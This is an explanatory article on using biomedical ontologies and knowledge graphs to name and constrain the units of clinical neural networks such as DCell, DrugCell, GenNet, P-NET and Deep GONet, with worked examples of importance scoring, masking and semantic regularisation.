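# Ontologies and knowledge graphs as explanations for clinical machine-learning models

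## What are biomedical ontologies, and why use them to explain a clinical model?

A biomedical ontology is a curated set of defined terms, such as "DNA repair" or "pneumonia", linked by relations such as "is a", so that specific terms sit under general ones. Biologists and hospitals use ontologies to record their findings in a common vocabulary. Since about 2018, machine-learning researchers have also used them to name the internal parts of models that predict a diagnosis, a prognosis or the response to a drug. Many of these models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose intermediate results have no names. A physician who wants to know why such a model flagged a patient finds only numbers. Names from an ontology could turn those numbers into statements about cell division or kidney disease. However, naming a part doesn't guarantee that it computes what the name suggests, and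 the explanation is useful only if it does.

In *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell cancerous from healthy tissue using microarrays, chips that measure gene activity with short DNA sequences called probes. Each tissue sample supplied 54,675 probe readings, and the network classified 95.7% of the 5,577 test samples correctly. When the team looked for the probes that mattered most to the cancer predictions, they found more than 1,000.

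A physician can do very little with a list of 1,000 probes, or even 200. An identifier like "231952_at" means nothing to a physician, and a list of gene names still leaves them to work out what the genes have in common. If 60 of 200 probes belong to genes that repair DNA, "DNA repair" summarizes those 60 probes in a term the physician can compare with what is known about the disease. This summary requires an existing record of which genes repair DNA.

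### One term of the Gene Ontology

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a vocabulary for what genes do, in any species. One of its terms, "mismatch repair" (GO:0006298), refers to the system that corrects a wrong base in a newly copied strand of DNA. FlyBase's *CV Term Report* (2026), an entry in the main database of fruit-fly genetics, lists the term's parent as "DNA repair", which has two parents of its own, "DNA metabolic process" and "DNA damage response". The children of "mismatch repair" include "meiotic mismatch repair", the version that operates while egg and sperm cells form. Because a term can have several parents, GO is a directed graph without cycles rather than a tree. Following the links upwards leads to more general terms and never back to the start.

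"Is a" is the most common relation, but Alliance of Genome Resources' *Relations* also lists "part of" and "regulates", so a term is not always a kind of the term above it. For example, FlyBase displays "regulation of mismatch repair" below "mismatch repair", though regulating a repair is not a kind of repair.

An annotation is a recorded link between a gene and an ontology term (or, in a hospital, between a patient's code and a term). In GO, each annotation comes with its evidence. For example, Mouse Genome Informatics, a database that collects annotations for mouse genes and their counterparts in other species, links the human gene MLH1 to mismatch repair, gives a code for the kind of experiment behind the link, and cites the article. It does the same for a second human gene, MSH6, based partly on direct laboratory assays. According to WikiPathways' *DNA mismatch repair (Homo sapiens)*,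 mutations in this gene family are associated with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer. A parent term includes the genes of all its children, so a gene that takes part in mismatch repair is also counted under DNA repair.

MLH1 has annotations in each of GO's three branches. "Chromatin binding" belongs to molecular function, which covers what a gene's product does at the molecular scale. "Nucleus" belongs to cellular component, which covers where in the cell the product acts. "Mismatch repair" belongs to biological process, which covers larger programmes that many molecules carry out together. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Gene Ontology overview*, "is a" links never cross between branches, although relations such as "part of" can. Builders of clinical models tend to want the biological process branch because diseases disturb whole processes.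 *Deep GONet* (Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2021) describes a cancer classifier built on this branch, in which 11,991 terms across 19 levels had probes from the study's chip beneath them.

The full ontology is several times larger. Gaudet reports 43,835 terms and 73,776 "is a" links for October 2015, and editors have kept adding, merging and retiring terms since. A model that takes its names from one year's release is therefore limited to the biology recorded in that release, including its gaps. A third of the probes on the chip that Bourgeais and colleagues used had no GO annotation.

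### Other vocabularies, and knowledge graphs

GO covers genes, but a clinical model may need terms for other things. Reactome describes molecular events as reactions with inputs, outputs and controllers, and groups them into named pathways. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains, arranges diagnosis codes in chapters and subdivisions, and hospitals use it for billing and statistics. SNOMED CT is a more detailed vocabulary for medical records, with terms for symptoms, findings and procedures as well as diagnoses. The Human Phenotype Ontology names the abnormalities that doctors observe in patients, such as seizures or an unusually small jaw, and is used mainly to diagnose rare genetic diseases.

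Strictly, Reactome is a store of detailed process models with a hierarchy of pathway names on top. Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* that model builders often keep the names and reduce each pathway to a set of genes. For Reactome's pathway on diseases of mismatch repair, MSigDB's *REACTOME DISEASES OF MISMATCH REPAIR MMR* lists five genes: MLH1, MSH2, MSH3, MSH6 and PMS2. The set omits the order of the reactions and which protein acts on which.

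A knowledge graph is a network of entities (genes, diseases, drugs, sometimes patients) with typed relations between them. It can hold both "metformin treats type 2 diabetes" and "MLH1 is associated with Lynch syndrome". An ontology is a restricted kind of knowledge graph, limited to defined terms and a short list of permitted relations. This restriction is useful to model builders. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) warn in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* that a neural network modelled on the most general knowledge graphs may grow so large that it fails to learn the relevant patterns.

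*Towards Semantic Integration for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the Biomedical Domain* (Pesquita, 2021) uses a hypothetical model to show what such background knowledge adds for a clinician. The model picks out patients with respiratory tract infections from their records. Patient A's record has "fever", B's has fever with infection and cough, and C's has "respiratory tract infection". The model selects B and C. Their records have little text in common, but in SNOMED CT both fall under "infectious process" and "respiratory finding", and the two patients share three of the six classes that describe them. This gives the doctor a reason to see B and C as alike. But that reason comes entirely from the records and the ontology and would be the same whatever the model had learned, so explaining the model itself requires looking inside it.

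### What there is to name inside a network

A neural network consists of simple calculating units in layers. The first layer holds the inputs, here one number per probe, and the last gives the probability of cancer. The units in between are hidden units, "hidden" only in the sense that their values appear neither in the data nor in the output. Each one multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and in most modern networks replaces a negative total with zero:

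$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

The result, $a$, is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Hanczar and colleagues used hidden layers of 500, 200 and 50 units. There are more than 27 million weights between the probes and the first hidden layer alone.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the known answers. The usual loss for a diagnosis is the cross-entropy, which for each patient is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the network gives a tumour sample a 90% probability of cancer, the sample adds about 0.1 to the loss; at 10%, it adds 2.3. The loss depends only on these probabilities, not on whether a hidden unit corresponds to anything a biologist would recognise, so a unit may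 end up tracking cell division, the laboratory that processed the sample, or some mixture without a name.

### Importance scores

An importance score estimates how much an input or a hidden unit contributed to a prediction. Much early work on gene-expression networks used the size of the weights as the score, but weights are the same for every patient and don't reflect differences in input values. For example, an input with a huge weight contributes nothing to the prediction for a patient in whom its value is zero.

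Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the patient's values into account. It distributes the output backwards, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what that unit passed forward. For example, a network might have two inputs, one hidden unit, one output and zero biases. The inputs are this patient's MLH1 activity, which is 4 and has a weight of 0.5, and MSH6 activity, which is 0.5 and has a weight of 1. The hidden unit receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from MLH1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from MSH6, so its activation is 2.5. Its link to the output has a weight of 2, so the output is 5.

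Going backwards, the whole 5 falls to the hidden unit, since nothing else feeds the output. Of the 2.5 that reached the hidden unit, 2 came from MLH1, which therefore scores 5 × 2/2.5 = 4. MSH6 scores 5 × 0.5/2.5 = 1. The two scores add up to 5 again, and MSH6 has twice the weight of MLH1 but a quarter of its relevance. In general, the relevance of unit $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

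where $a_i$ is its activation, $w_{ij}$ the weight of its link to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ the relevance that unit $j$ has already received. Scores can be negative. With a weight of −1 for MSH6, the hidden unit's activation falls to 1.5 and the output to 3, and the scores become 4 and −1: MSH6 now counts against the prediction. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the scores explode, so in practice one adds a small constant to it.

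DeepLIFT, a related method, explains a difference in output rather than the total output. It compares the patient with a reference input, such as an average healthy profile, and divides the change in output among the inputs that differ. SHAP, which is based on game theory, averages the change in output from adding an input to every possible combination of the other inputs. With thousands of genes, this average can only be approximated. Hanczar and colleagues preferred LRP partly because it is hard to justify any reference profile for gene expression. They also found that the gradient-based methods they compared, a family in which they include LRP and DeepLIFT, gave correlated results on their data, so the choice among them may matter less than the debate suggests.

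If we name the hidden unit in the example "mismatch repair", the explanation becomes "mismatch repair contributed 5 to the cancer score", which is the kind of sentence a physician can use. But the name isn't used in the calculation, so renaming the unit "fatty acid metabolism" would leave every score unchanged.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what experts already believe, and faithful if it correctly describes the computation that the model performs. Plausibility is much easier to check, so researchers often test that. Hanczar and colleagues compared LRP with weight-based scores by checking which method's top genes had more recorded links to cancer in DisGeNET, a public collection of gene–disease associations. LRP did better. Its p-values were around 0.05 for most list lengths, while those for the weight-based lists fell below 0.1 at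 only one length. This is decent evidence that LRP gives more plausible lists, but it supports faithfulness only if the network learned the known biology of cancer, which is what researchers would use the explanation to find out.

The same paper advises trusting a model more when its explanation fits known biology, and suspecting overfitting or biased data when the explanation conflicts with it. The advice is sound for faithful explanations. If a model relies on a laboratory artefact, a faithful explanation should look wrong to a doctor, who can then catch the fault. If the explanation would look right regardless of what the model relies on, the doctor gets no such warning.

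Deep GONet contains a hidden unit whose name does not match what it responds to. Bourgeais and colleagues named each hidden unit after a GO term and trained the network in a way that discouraged links absent from GO. One unit was named "negative regulation of chemokine (C-C motif) ligand 4 production", and LRP ranked it 15th in importance among the 1,574 units in its layer. Chemokines are signals that attract immune cells, and immune activity around a tumour is common, so few physicians would object to seeing the term in an explanation of a cancer diagnosis. But when the team set every probe to zero except the two that GO links to this term, the unit did not respond. Of the 1,000 strongest probe connections that GO does not support, 890 ran to this unit, and Bourgeais and colleagues concluded that training had turned it into a channel for probes without GO annotations. Most of the important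 units did respond to their own probes, but neither this unit's name nor its importance score would have shown that it did not.

### Four ways to name a unit

A concept neuron is a hidden unit named after a human concept, and researchers can name one in four ways. With later labelling, they train an ordinary network, find the genes that most affect a unit, and look for ontology terms that those genes share. With supervision, they train the unit to predict a concept already recorded for each patient. With a penalty, they assign the names before training and add a term to the training loss that discourages links outside the ontology, as in Deep GONet. With wiring, they also assign the names before training, but remove those links altogether. In a search covering 2018 to 2024, Selby and colleagues found 86 papers on wiring, which called the networks "visible", "biologically informed" or "knowledge-primed",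 among other names.

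## How is an ontology built into a network's wiring?

To wire an ontology into a network, researchers pick a set of its terms, give each term its own unit, and delete every link that has no counterpart in the ontology. Training then adjusts the remaining weights. The result is an ontology-constrained network. Deep GONet only penalized unsupported links, and one of its units still relied on them after training. Fixed wiring prevents this by removing those links.

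### Choosing the terms

GO's tens of thousands of terms are far too many for a study of a thousand patients, and many are close to redundant. A parent that gets nearly all its genes from one child adds a unit and a name but hardly any information, so builders prune the ontology first. *Discovering the mechanism of action of drugs with a sparse explainable network* (2023) introduces SparseGO, a network that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs, and gives its pruning rules. In the version that reads gene activity, a term stayed only if it had at least 5 annotated genes and, where it had children, at least 10 genes that set it apart from them. The hierarchy could be at most eight terms deep. When a term failed these tests, its genes and children passed to its parents.

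The user sets the thresholds, and they determine which names can appear in an explanation. If "mismatch repair" doesn't meet them, its genes are assigned directly to "DNA repair", and the explanation can never show that mismatch repair in particular mattered.

### The mask, with numbers

The deletion itself is one multiplication. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, write the output of a layer as

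$$y = f\big((M \odot W)^{\top} x + b\big)$$

Here $x$ holds the values from the layer below, $b$ holds the biases, and $f$ is the activation function. $W$ is the usual weight matrix, with a row for each lower unit and a column for each upper unit. $M$ is the mask, a matrix of the same shape with a 1 where the ontology has a link and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each weight by the mask entry in the same position.

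Suppose a network has four genes, two terms and one parent term. MLH1 and MSH6 belong to "mismatch repair", OGG1 and NTHL1 belong to "base-excision repair", and both terms sit under "DNA repair". With the genes as rows in that order and the two terms as columns, the mask and some invented weights give

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.8\\1&-0.4\\0.3&0.2\\-0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\quad M \odot W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\1&0\\0&0.2\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

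In this example, all biases are zero and each unit replaces a negative total with zero. For a patient whose gene activities are 2, 1, 3 and 1, the mismatch repair unit computes 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the base-excision unit computes 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. If their links to the parent have weights of 1.5 and −1, the "DNA repair" unit computes 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2, which a final output unit can turn into a probability. Without the mask, OGG1 and NTHL1 would have added 0.3 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.3 to the "mismatch repair" unit, although neither gene belongs to that term.

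A deleted weight can't creep back during training, because changing a weight that the mask multiplies by zero doesn't change the loss at all.

A fully connected version of this network needs 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 weights between the genes and the parent, and the masked version needs 6. The difference grows quickly with size. With 10,000 genes and 1,000 terms, full connection takes 10 million weights. If each gene belongs to five terms, the mask leaves 50,000. The second reason people build these models, besides the names, is that a network with fewer weights is less able to memorise the quirks of a small set of patients.

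The mask controls which genes can reach a unit but not how the unit uses them. Thapa and colleagues point out that training can shrink most of a term's weights to almost nothing, so a unit labelled "mismatch repair" might depend on MLH1 alone. Genes also tend to belong to many terms, and a useful signal can travel through any of them. If the process that matters is missing from the ontology, the signal will go through terms that share its genes.

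### Links that skip levels

Ontologies don't divide evenly into layers. Some genes are annotated directly to "DNA repair" and to none of its child terms, and one branch of a pathway hierarchy may have three levels while its neighbour has six. But standard neural-network software is designed for networks in which each layer passes its values to the next.

One solution is to fill the missing levels in short branches with dummy units that are meant only to relay a value upwards. According to Selby and colleagues, P-NET, the prostate cancer network of Elmarakeby and colleagues, does this. But each dummy unit applies its own activation function, which distorts the value. P-NET uses the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A dummy unit with a weight of 1 and no bias would turn inputs of 2 and 4 into 0.96 and 1.00, nearly erasing the twofold difference.

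The other solution is a skip connection, a direct link from a lower layer to a unit several layers above. The parent receives the gene's value along with the outputs of its child terms, and the mask gains a row for the gene. The drug-response model DrugCell uses skip connections, as do knowledge-primed neural networks, which *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* describes as networks of proteins and genes joined by known regulatory relations. Skip connections take more programming, but the gene's value reaches the parent undistorted.

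### DCell

The line of deep networks structured like GO began with DCell, which predicts how well a yeast cell grows when certain of its genes are disrupted (Ma et al., 2018, *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*). Ma and colleagues trained it on several million genotypes, far more data than any clinical study has. The version built on GO has 2,526 terms. According to the Ideker Lab, where the team built DCell, each term's units take input only from the units of its child terms and send output only to those of its parent terms.

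DCell gives each term a group of units, on the grounds that a cell component often does several jobs and a single number can't capture its state. *Modeling Structure in a Cell*, a set of reading notes that quotes the paper, reports 20 to 1,075 units per term. Using several units makes the model more flexible but the names harder to use. "Mismatch repair" had the value 2 in the toy network, while a term's state in DCell is a list of at least 20 numbers, none of which has its own name.

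A deep hierarchy also creates a problem for training. The loss depends on the output at the top, and the correction it sends down has to pass through every level before it reaches the specific terms near the genes. DCell therefore attaches an extra output to each term, which tries to predict growth from that term's units alone. The loss of such a network has the form

$$L = \ell(\hat{y}_{\text{root}}, y) + \alpha \sum_{t \neq \text{root}} \ell(\hat{y}_t, y)$$

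where $y$ is the measured growth, $\hat{y}_t$ the prediction from term $t$, $\ell$ the error of a single prediction, and $\alpha$ a constant that sets how much the extra outputs count. The extra outputs make it possible to ask how much each term's state reveals about growth. But they also train every term's units to predict growth, whatever the term is called.

Ma and colleagues scored the terms and found that 484 of them, about a fifth, accounted for 80% of the importance for growth. Crawford and Greene (2019), in *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, describe DCell's accuracy as comparable to that of an unconstrained network. They also describe DeepGO, which predicts a protein's function from its sequence with a network structured by GO. Its developers later outperformed it with a network that ignored the hierarchy.

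### DrugCell

*Predicting Drug Response and Synergy Using a Deep Learning Model* (Kuenzi, Park and colleagues, 2020) adapts the design from yeast to human tumours in a network called DrugCell. The network is designed to predict how strongly a drug will affect a particular line of cancer cells. It has two branches because drugs have no place in GO's hierarchy of biological processes.

The first branch represents the tumour. It takes as input 3,008 genes that are often mutated in cancer, each marked 1 if the cell line carries a mutation and 0 if not. A typical cell line had mutations in 73 of them. These inputs feed into 2,086 biological processes from GO, arranged in six layers. Each process has six units, for a total of 12,516. The second branch represents the drug and is an ordinary network without named units, so the names cover only the tumour's side of the calculation. Its input is the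 drug's Morgan fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that records which small chemical fragments the molecule contains. A further layer combines the outputs of the two branches and produces the predicted response.

Kuenzi and colleagues trained the model on 509,294 pairs of a cell line and a drug, drawn from 1,235 cell lines and 684 drugs. They measured accuracy with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks all responses in the right order and 0 if its ranking is no better than random. The correlation was 0.80 over all pairs, but the median for single drugs was only 0.37, with values ranging from −0.29 to 0.83.

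The two figures measure different things. Some drugs are toxic to most cells and others to few, and a model can get a good overall ranking largely by telling these drugs apart. A doctor considering a particular drug wants to know which tumours will respond to it. The figure for that task is 0.37, and this is also the part of the prediction that depends on the GO branch. A comparison network given only the drug's structure and the tissue the cells came from reached 0.18, but elastic net, a form of linear regression, reached 0.35.

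A conventional network with the same numbers of units, layers and connections did about as well as DrugCell. Kuenzi and colleagues reasonably present this as interpretability without a loss of performance, but it also means the ontology did not improve the predictions.

Each term in DrugCell has six units, so DrugCell scores them as a group using relative local improvement in predictive power (RLIPP), a measure from DCell. RLIPP compares how well a term's units predict a drug's effect with how well the units of its child terms do. A term scores high if it adds something to what its children already contain, and low if it only relays the result of one child, however strongly it influences the output.

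Later work has changed parts of the design. *Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model* (2024) keeps the same 2,086 processes but adds gene activity and gene copy numbers to the mutations. Selby and colleagues report that another team got better predictions by merging the drug and tumour information earlier in the network. They also describe ParsVNN, which prunes redundant links from such a hierarchy. It cut the number of genes by up to 90% and still predicted better than DrugCell on five datasets, so much of the original wiring was unnecessary for prediction.

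### GenNet

A genetic study can have millions of inputs, called variants, which are places in the DNA where people differ. This makes a fully connected network impractical. The schizophrenia data used in *GenNet framework* (van Hilten, Kushner and colleagues, 2021) had 1,288,701 variants and 21,390 genes, so linking every variant to every gene would take about 27.6 billion weights. GenNet links each variant only to the gene it belongs to, which takes about 1.3 million weights if each variant belongs to one gene. The same method handled nearly 7 million variants from the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

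This first layer needs only a record of which variants belong to which gene. Further layers can group the genes by tissue or by pathway. Van Hilten and colleagues took their pathways from KEGG, the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, whose pathways have three levels of names.

They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen control. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. For schizophrenia, the network with gene units averaged 0.715 over ten runs. LASSO, a linear method that drops weak inputs, averaged 0.644. The gene network matched or beat LASSO on every trait except black hair.

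Adding pathway layers mostly reduced performance. The AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.77 for red hair and from 0.75 to 0.50, which is chance, for blue eyes. Van Hilten and colleagues attributed the generally weaker results to the many genes that have no pathway annotation. In a strictly wired network, such a gene has no connection to the output.

The breast cancer results show that a network can produce a plausible explanation even when it predicts poorly. The pathway network had an AUC of 0.51, so it had learned next to nothing about who had the disease. Yet 57.1% of the importance went to KEGG's group "Human Diseases", including 6.5% to "Pathways in cancer", a plausible name to find in a cancer model. These percentages are shares of a total, so they can be calculated for any set of weights, including useless ones.

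### P-NET

P-NET is the best-known ontology-constrained network for a clinical question. Elmarakeby and colleagues trained it to tell primary prostate cancer from castration-resistant prostate cancer, an advanced form that keeps growing after treatment cuts off the male hormones it normally depends on. The data came from 1,013 patients, 680 with primary tumours and 333 with resistant ones.

**Inputs and layers.** Each of the 9,229 genes has three inputs: whether it is mutated, whether the tumour has many extra copies of it, and whether the tumour has lost it. These three feed one unit for the gene. Five layers of Reactome pathways, 3,007 in all, sit above the gene layer, from narrow pathways at the bottom to broad processes at the top. The builders start with the pathways that have no parent and work downwards, one generation of children per layer, to a depth they choose.

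The whole network has just over 71,000 weights. A fully connected network with the same units would have over 270 million. Most of the difference is in the first step, where connecting all 27,687 inputs to all 9,229 genes would require about 256 million weights.

P-NET places an output after every hidden layer rather than at every term. Each output estimates the probability of resistant cancer from its layer alone. Outputs from higher layers count more in the training loss because those layers have fewer weights and fit the data less easily. The final prediction is the average of all the outputs.

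One of the six outputs in this average comes straight from the gene layer, so part of every prediction never passes through a pathway unit. A diagram that traces the result from genes through pathways to the diagnosis leaves out this direct route.

**Importance scores.** P-NET's scores come from DeepLIFT, applied to the units of each layer for one patient at a time. To get one score per unit, Elmarakeby and colleagues add up its scores over all the patients in the test set and drop the sign:

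$$C_i = \Big|\sum_{s} C_i^{(s)}\Big|$$

where $C_i^{(s)}$ is the score of unit $i$ for patient $s$. Since the sum comes before the absolute value, opposite effects cancel. A pathway that adds 0.4 to the score of half the patients and takes 0.4 from the other half gets a total of zero, though it matters to each of them. The ranking therefore describes the average direction over the group and can't stand in for an explanation of a single patient's result.

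**Correction for degree.** Well-studied genes belong to many pathways, and a unit with many links tends to collect a high score for that reason alone. The number of links a unit has, counting those that come in and those that go out, is its degree. P-NET divides a unit's score by its degree, but only if the degree exceeds the mean by more than five standard deviations:

$$C_i^{\text{adj}} = \begin{cases} C_i / d_i & \text{if } d_i > \mu + 5\sigma \\ C_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

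Here $d_i$ is the degree of the unit, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the degrees. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 8, the threshold is 50. A raw score of 5.1 then falls to 0.1 for a gene with 51 links but stays at 5.1 for a gene with 50. The correction removes the most extreme hubs from the top of the list, but well-studied genes below the threshold keep their advantage.

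**Accuracy.** On patients kept out of training, P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93 and classified 83% of tumours correctly, compared with about 67% if every tumour had been labelled primary. It did better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. On two outside groups of patients, it recognised 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones. Some of its mistakes may have been informative, since patients whose primary tumours it wrongly classified as resistant were more likely to have a biochemical recurrence, a return of the cancer that first shows up in blood tests.

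The comparison with dense networks is not decisive. Elmarakeby and colleagues trained a fully connected network with the same number of weights as P-NET on between 100 and 811 patients. P-NET had the higher average AUC at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only up to 500 patients. Matching the number of weights also severely limits a dense network, because with 27,687 inputs, 71,000 weights are enough for only two or three units in the first hidden layer. A larger dense network, with as many units and layers as P-NET and 14 million weights, also did worse than P-NET, which is better evidence. Together, the results suggest that the sparse wiring helped when patients were few, as the argument from the number of weights would predict.

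The scores led the team to MDM4, a gene they then tested in cancer cells. Selby and colleagues report that a second group has since reproduced P-NET's results with newer software.

### What the field has and hasn't settled

Of the 86 papers that Selby and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 46 dealt with cancer, 13 with drug response, and only three each with schizophrenia and COVID-19. More than half used gene activity as an input. KEGG and Reactome tied as the most common sources of structure, followed by GO and MSigDB. Many teams used the same public tumour datasets, which makes results easier to repeat but leaves open how well they apply to other patients.

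There is no standard way to turn a hierarchy into layers. Among the models in the review, 40 had a single level of pathways and 29 had several. Papers often don't explain what counts as a top-level process, or whether the builders merged or cut off the levels in between. The number of units per term also varies. In addition to the named units, 35 of the models have fully connected hidden layers whose units have no names, often with no stated reason for including them. These layers can recombine the named units in any way that helps the prediction, so the part of the model that a reader can interpret may end well before the output.

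Fifty-six papers compared their model with traditional methods and 54 with networks without biological wiring, but only 22 compared it with another ontology-constrained network. Selby and colleagues conclude that these models usually perform about as well as denser ones, and sometimes better. They suspect that some of the dense networks were unfairly weak baselines, because those networks merged different kinds of data at the input, which is not the best design for a dense network.

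Few studies have examined the choice of ontology, even though the ontology supplies every name in the explanation. One exception is PINNet, which has one version built from GO and another from KEGG. Both outperformed the networks without biological wiring, but their accuracy differed, and a support vector machine could still beat them. Readers of most other papers can't tell whether a different database would have ranked different processes highest.

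## How does semantic regularisation work?

Fixed wiring discards any gene that the ontology doesn't annotate, however well the gene predicts the disease. In Deep GONet's main dataset, it would have discarded a third of the probes. *Interpretation of deep learning for phenotype prediction from gene expression data* (Bourgeais, 2022) gives the share as 67.4% for the project's second dataset. GO also contains errors. Bourgeais and colleagues therefore kept all the links in Deep GONet and penalised those that GO doesn't support.

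Semantic regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to push a network's weights or activations to agree with an ontology. People use the name loosely, and the penalty is sometimes based on a gene network rather than an ontology. Bourgeais and colleagues call their penalty "customized" or "adaptive" regularisation, while other teams write of soft constraints or graph regularisation.

### The penalty on unsupported links

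Deep GONet's training loss has two parts:

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \alpha \sum_{l} \big\| W^{(l)} \odot (1 - M^{(l)}) \big\|_2^2$$

$W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that lead into layer $l$, and $M^{(l)}$ is the same kind of mask as in a wired network. The loss uses $1 - M^{(l)}$, which picks out the links that GO lacks. Its second part is the sum of the squared weights of those links, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the builder chooses. Links into the final output unit are exempt from this penalty.

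Three of the weights that lead into the "mismatch repair" unit of the toy network are 1 from MSH6, 0.3 from OGG1 and −0.6 from NTHL1. Only MSH6 belongs to the term, so its weight adds nothing to the penalty, however large it is. The other two weights give a penalty of 0.3² + (−0.6)² = 0.45, which adds 0.045 to the loss when $\alpha$ = 0.1.

Each training step moves a weight against the slope of the loss. The slope of $\alpha w^2$ is $2\alpha w$, which is 0.06 for OGG1 and −0.12 for NTHL1. With a step size of 0.5, OGG1's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and NTHL1's moves from −0.6 to −0.54, while MSH6's stays at 1. Both unsupported weights lose a tenth of their size per step, so after ten steps they are about 0.10 and −0.21.

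The cross-entropy also affects these weights. Suppose OGG1 helps to detect the cancer, and raising its weight lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.04. The weight then settles where the penalty rises at the same rate, at $2\alpha w$ = 0.04. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, that gives a weight of 0.2; with $\alpha$ = 1, it gives 0.02. An unsupported link can therefore survive if it is useful enough. The method is designed to allow this, but it is also a weakness.

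Because the penalty squares each weight, it is smaller when a signal is spread over many links. One unsupported link with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the penalty before multiplication by $\alpha$. A hundred unsupported links with weights of 0.002 each have the same total weight but add only 0.0004. Genes often rise and fall together, so a hundred probes can easily replace one. This may help explain why the chemokine unit in Deep GONet ended up with hundreds of unsupported probe links despite the penalty.

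The squared penalty is known as L2. The main alternative, L1, adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it shrinks every weight by the same amount per step, whatever its size. In the example, L1 takes 0.05 off each unsupported weight per step, so OGG1 reaches exactly zero after six steps and NTHL1 after twelve. Under L2, they keep shrinking but never reach zero. The L1 penalty is also the same for a hundred tiny links as for one link with their total weight. For comparison, Bourgeais and colleagues applied ordinary L1 and L2 penalties to all links, supported or not. They didn't report an L1 penalty on the unsupported links alone, which would have been the natural way to remove most of them completely.

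*Transfer Orthology Networks* (2025) generalises Deep GONet's penalty. Its network translates gene activity from one species to another, and its prior knowledge supports links between orthologous genes, which descend from the same gene in a common ancestor. The loss contains two squared penalties, one for unsupported links with strength $\alpha$ and one for supported links with strength $\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives Deep GONet's penalty, while setting the two strengths equal gives ordinary L2, in which the prior knowledge has no influence. When $\alpha$ is far larger than $\beta$, the result approaches fixed wiring.

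### What happened as the penalty grew

Bourgeais and colleagues tested Deep GONet on two datasets. The first has 22,309 microarray samples from 17 types of tissue, and the task is to tell cancer from healthy tissue. The second comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data, and has 5,982 tumours of 11 types plus 482 normal samples. The task for this dataset is to identify the type of cancer.

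The hidden layers represent levels 7 to 2 of GO's biological process branch, where a term's level is the length of its longest path to the root. The most specific layer has 1,574 units and the most general has 90. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the microarray network has about 90 million links. GO supports about 48,000 of them, or 0.05%.

The team trained ten networks from different random starting weights for each value of $\alpha$. They also compared the average size of supported and unsupported weights. The microarray results were as follows:

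| $\alpha$ | Test accuracy | Average supported weight divided by average unsupported weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.945 | below 10 |
| 0.01 | about 0.92 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 | about 0.9 in some networks, 0.66 in others | between 1,000 and 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.66 | about 10,000 |

With an ordinary L1 or L2 penalty, the ratio stayed at 1 for every $\alpha$, as expected from penalties that treat all links alike. Bourgeais and colleagues chose $\alpha$ = 0.01 as the best compromise and concluded that the resulting network was very close to GO, since most unsupported weights were near zero.

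The network has nearly 1,900 unsupported links for each supported one, so even if the average supported weight is 1,000 times larger, the unsupported links have almost twice as much weight in total. Many of these tiny weights probably cancel one another, so the total doesn't measure how much information they pass on. But it does mean that we can't assume links with near-zero weights are unused. In the first layer, the weakest link supported by GO ranked about 33 millionth by size, below a great many unsupported links.

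### Did it match an ordinary network?

Bourgeais and colleagues describe Deep GONet's performance as equivalent to that of existing methods. This is fair for the TCGA data, where Deep GONet classified 97.0% of the test samples correctly, compared with 96.2% for a plain network and 97.7% for a support vector machine.

On the microarray data, Deep GONet reached an accuracy of 0.925 and the plain network 0.951. Deep GONet therefore made about 335 errors on the 4,462 test samples, and the plain network about 219. Part of the gap may come from the networks' different shapes, since the plain one had only three hidden layers. With the same layers but a negligible penalty, Deep GONet reached 0.945, so the penalty itself lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Bourgeais later put the loss at roughly 3%. The loss matters, but a hospital might accept it in exchange for a trustworthy explanation.

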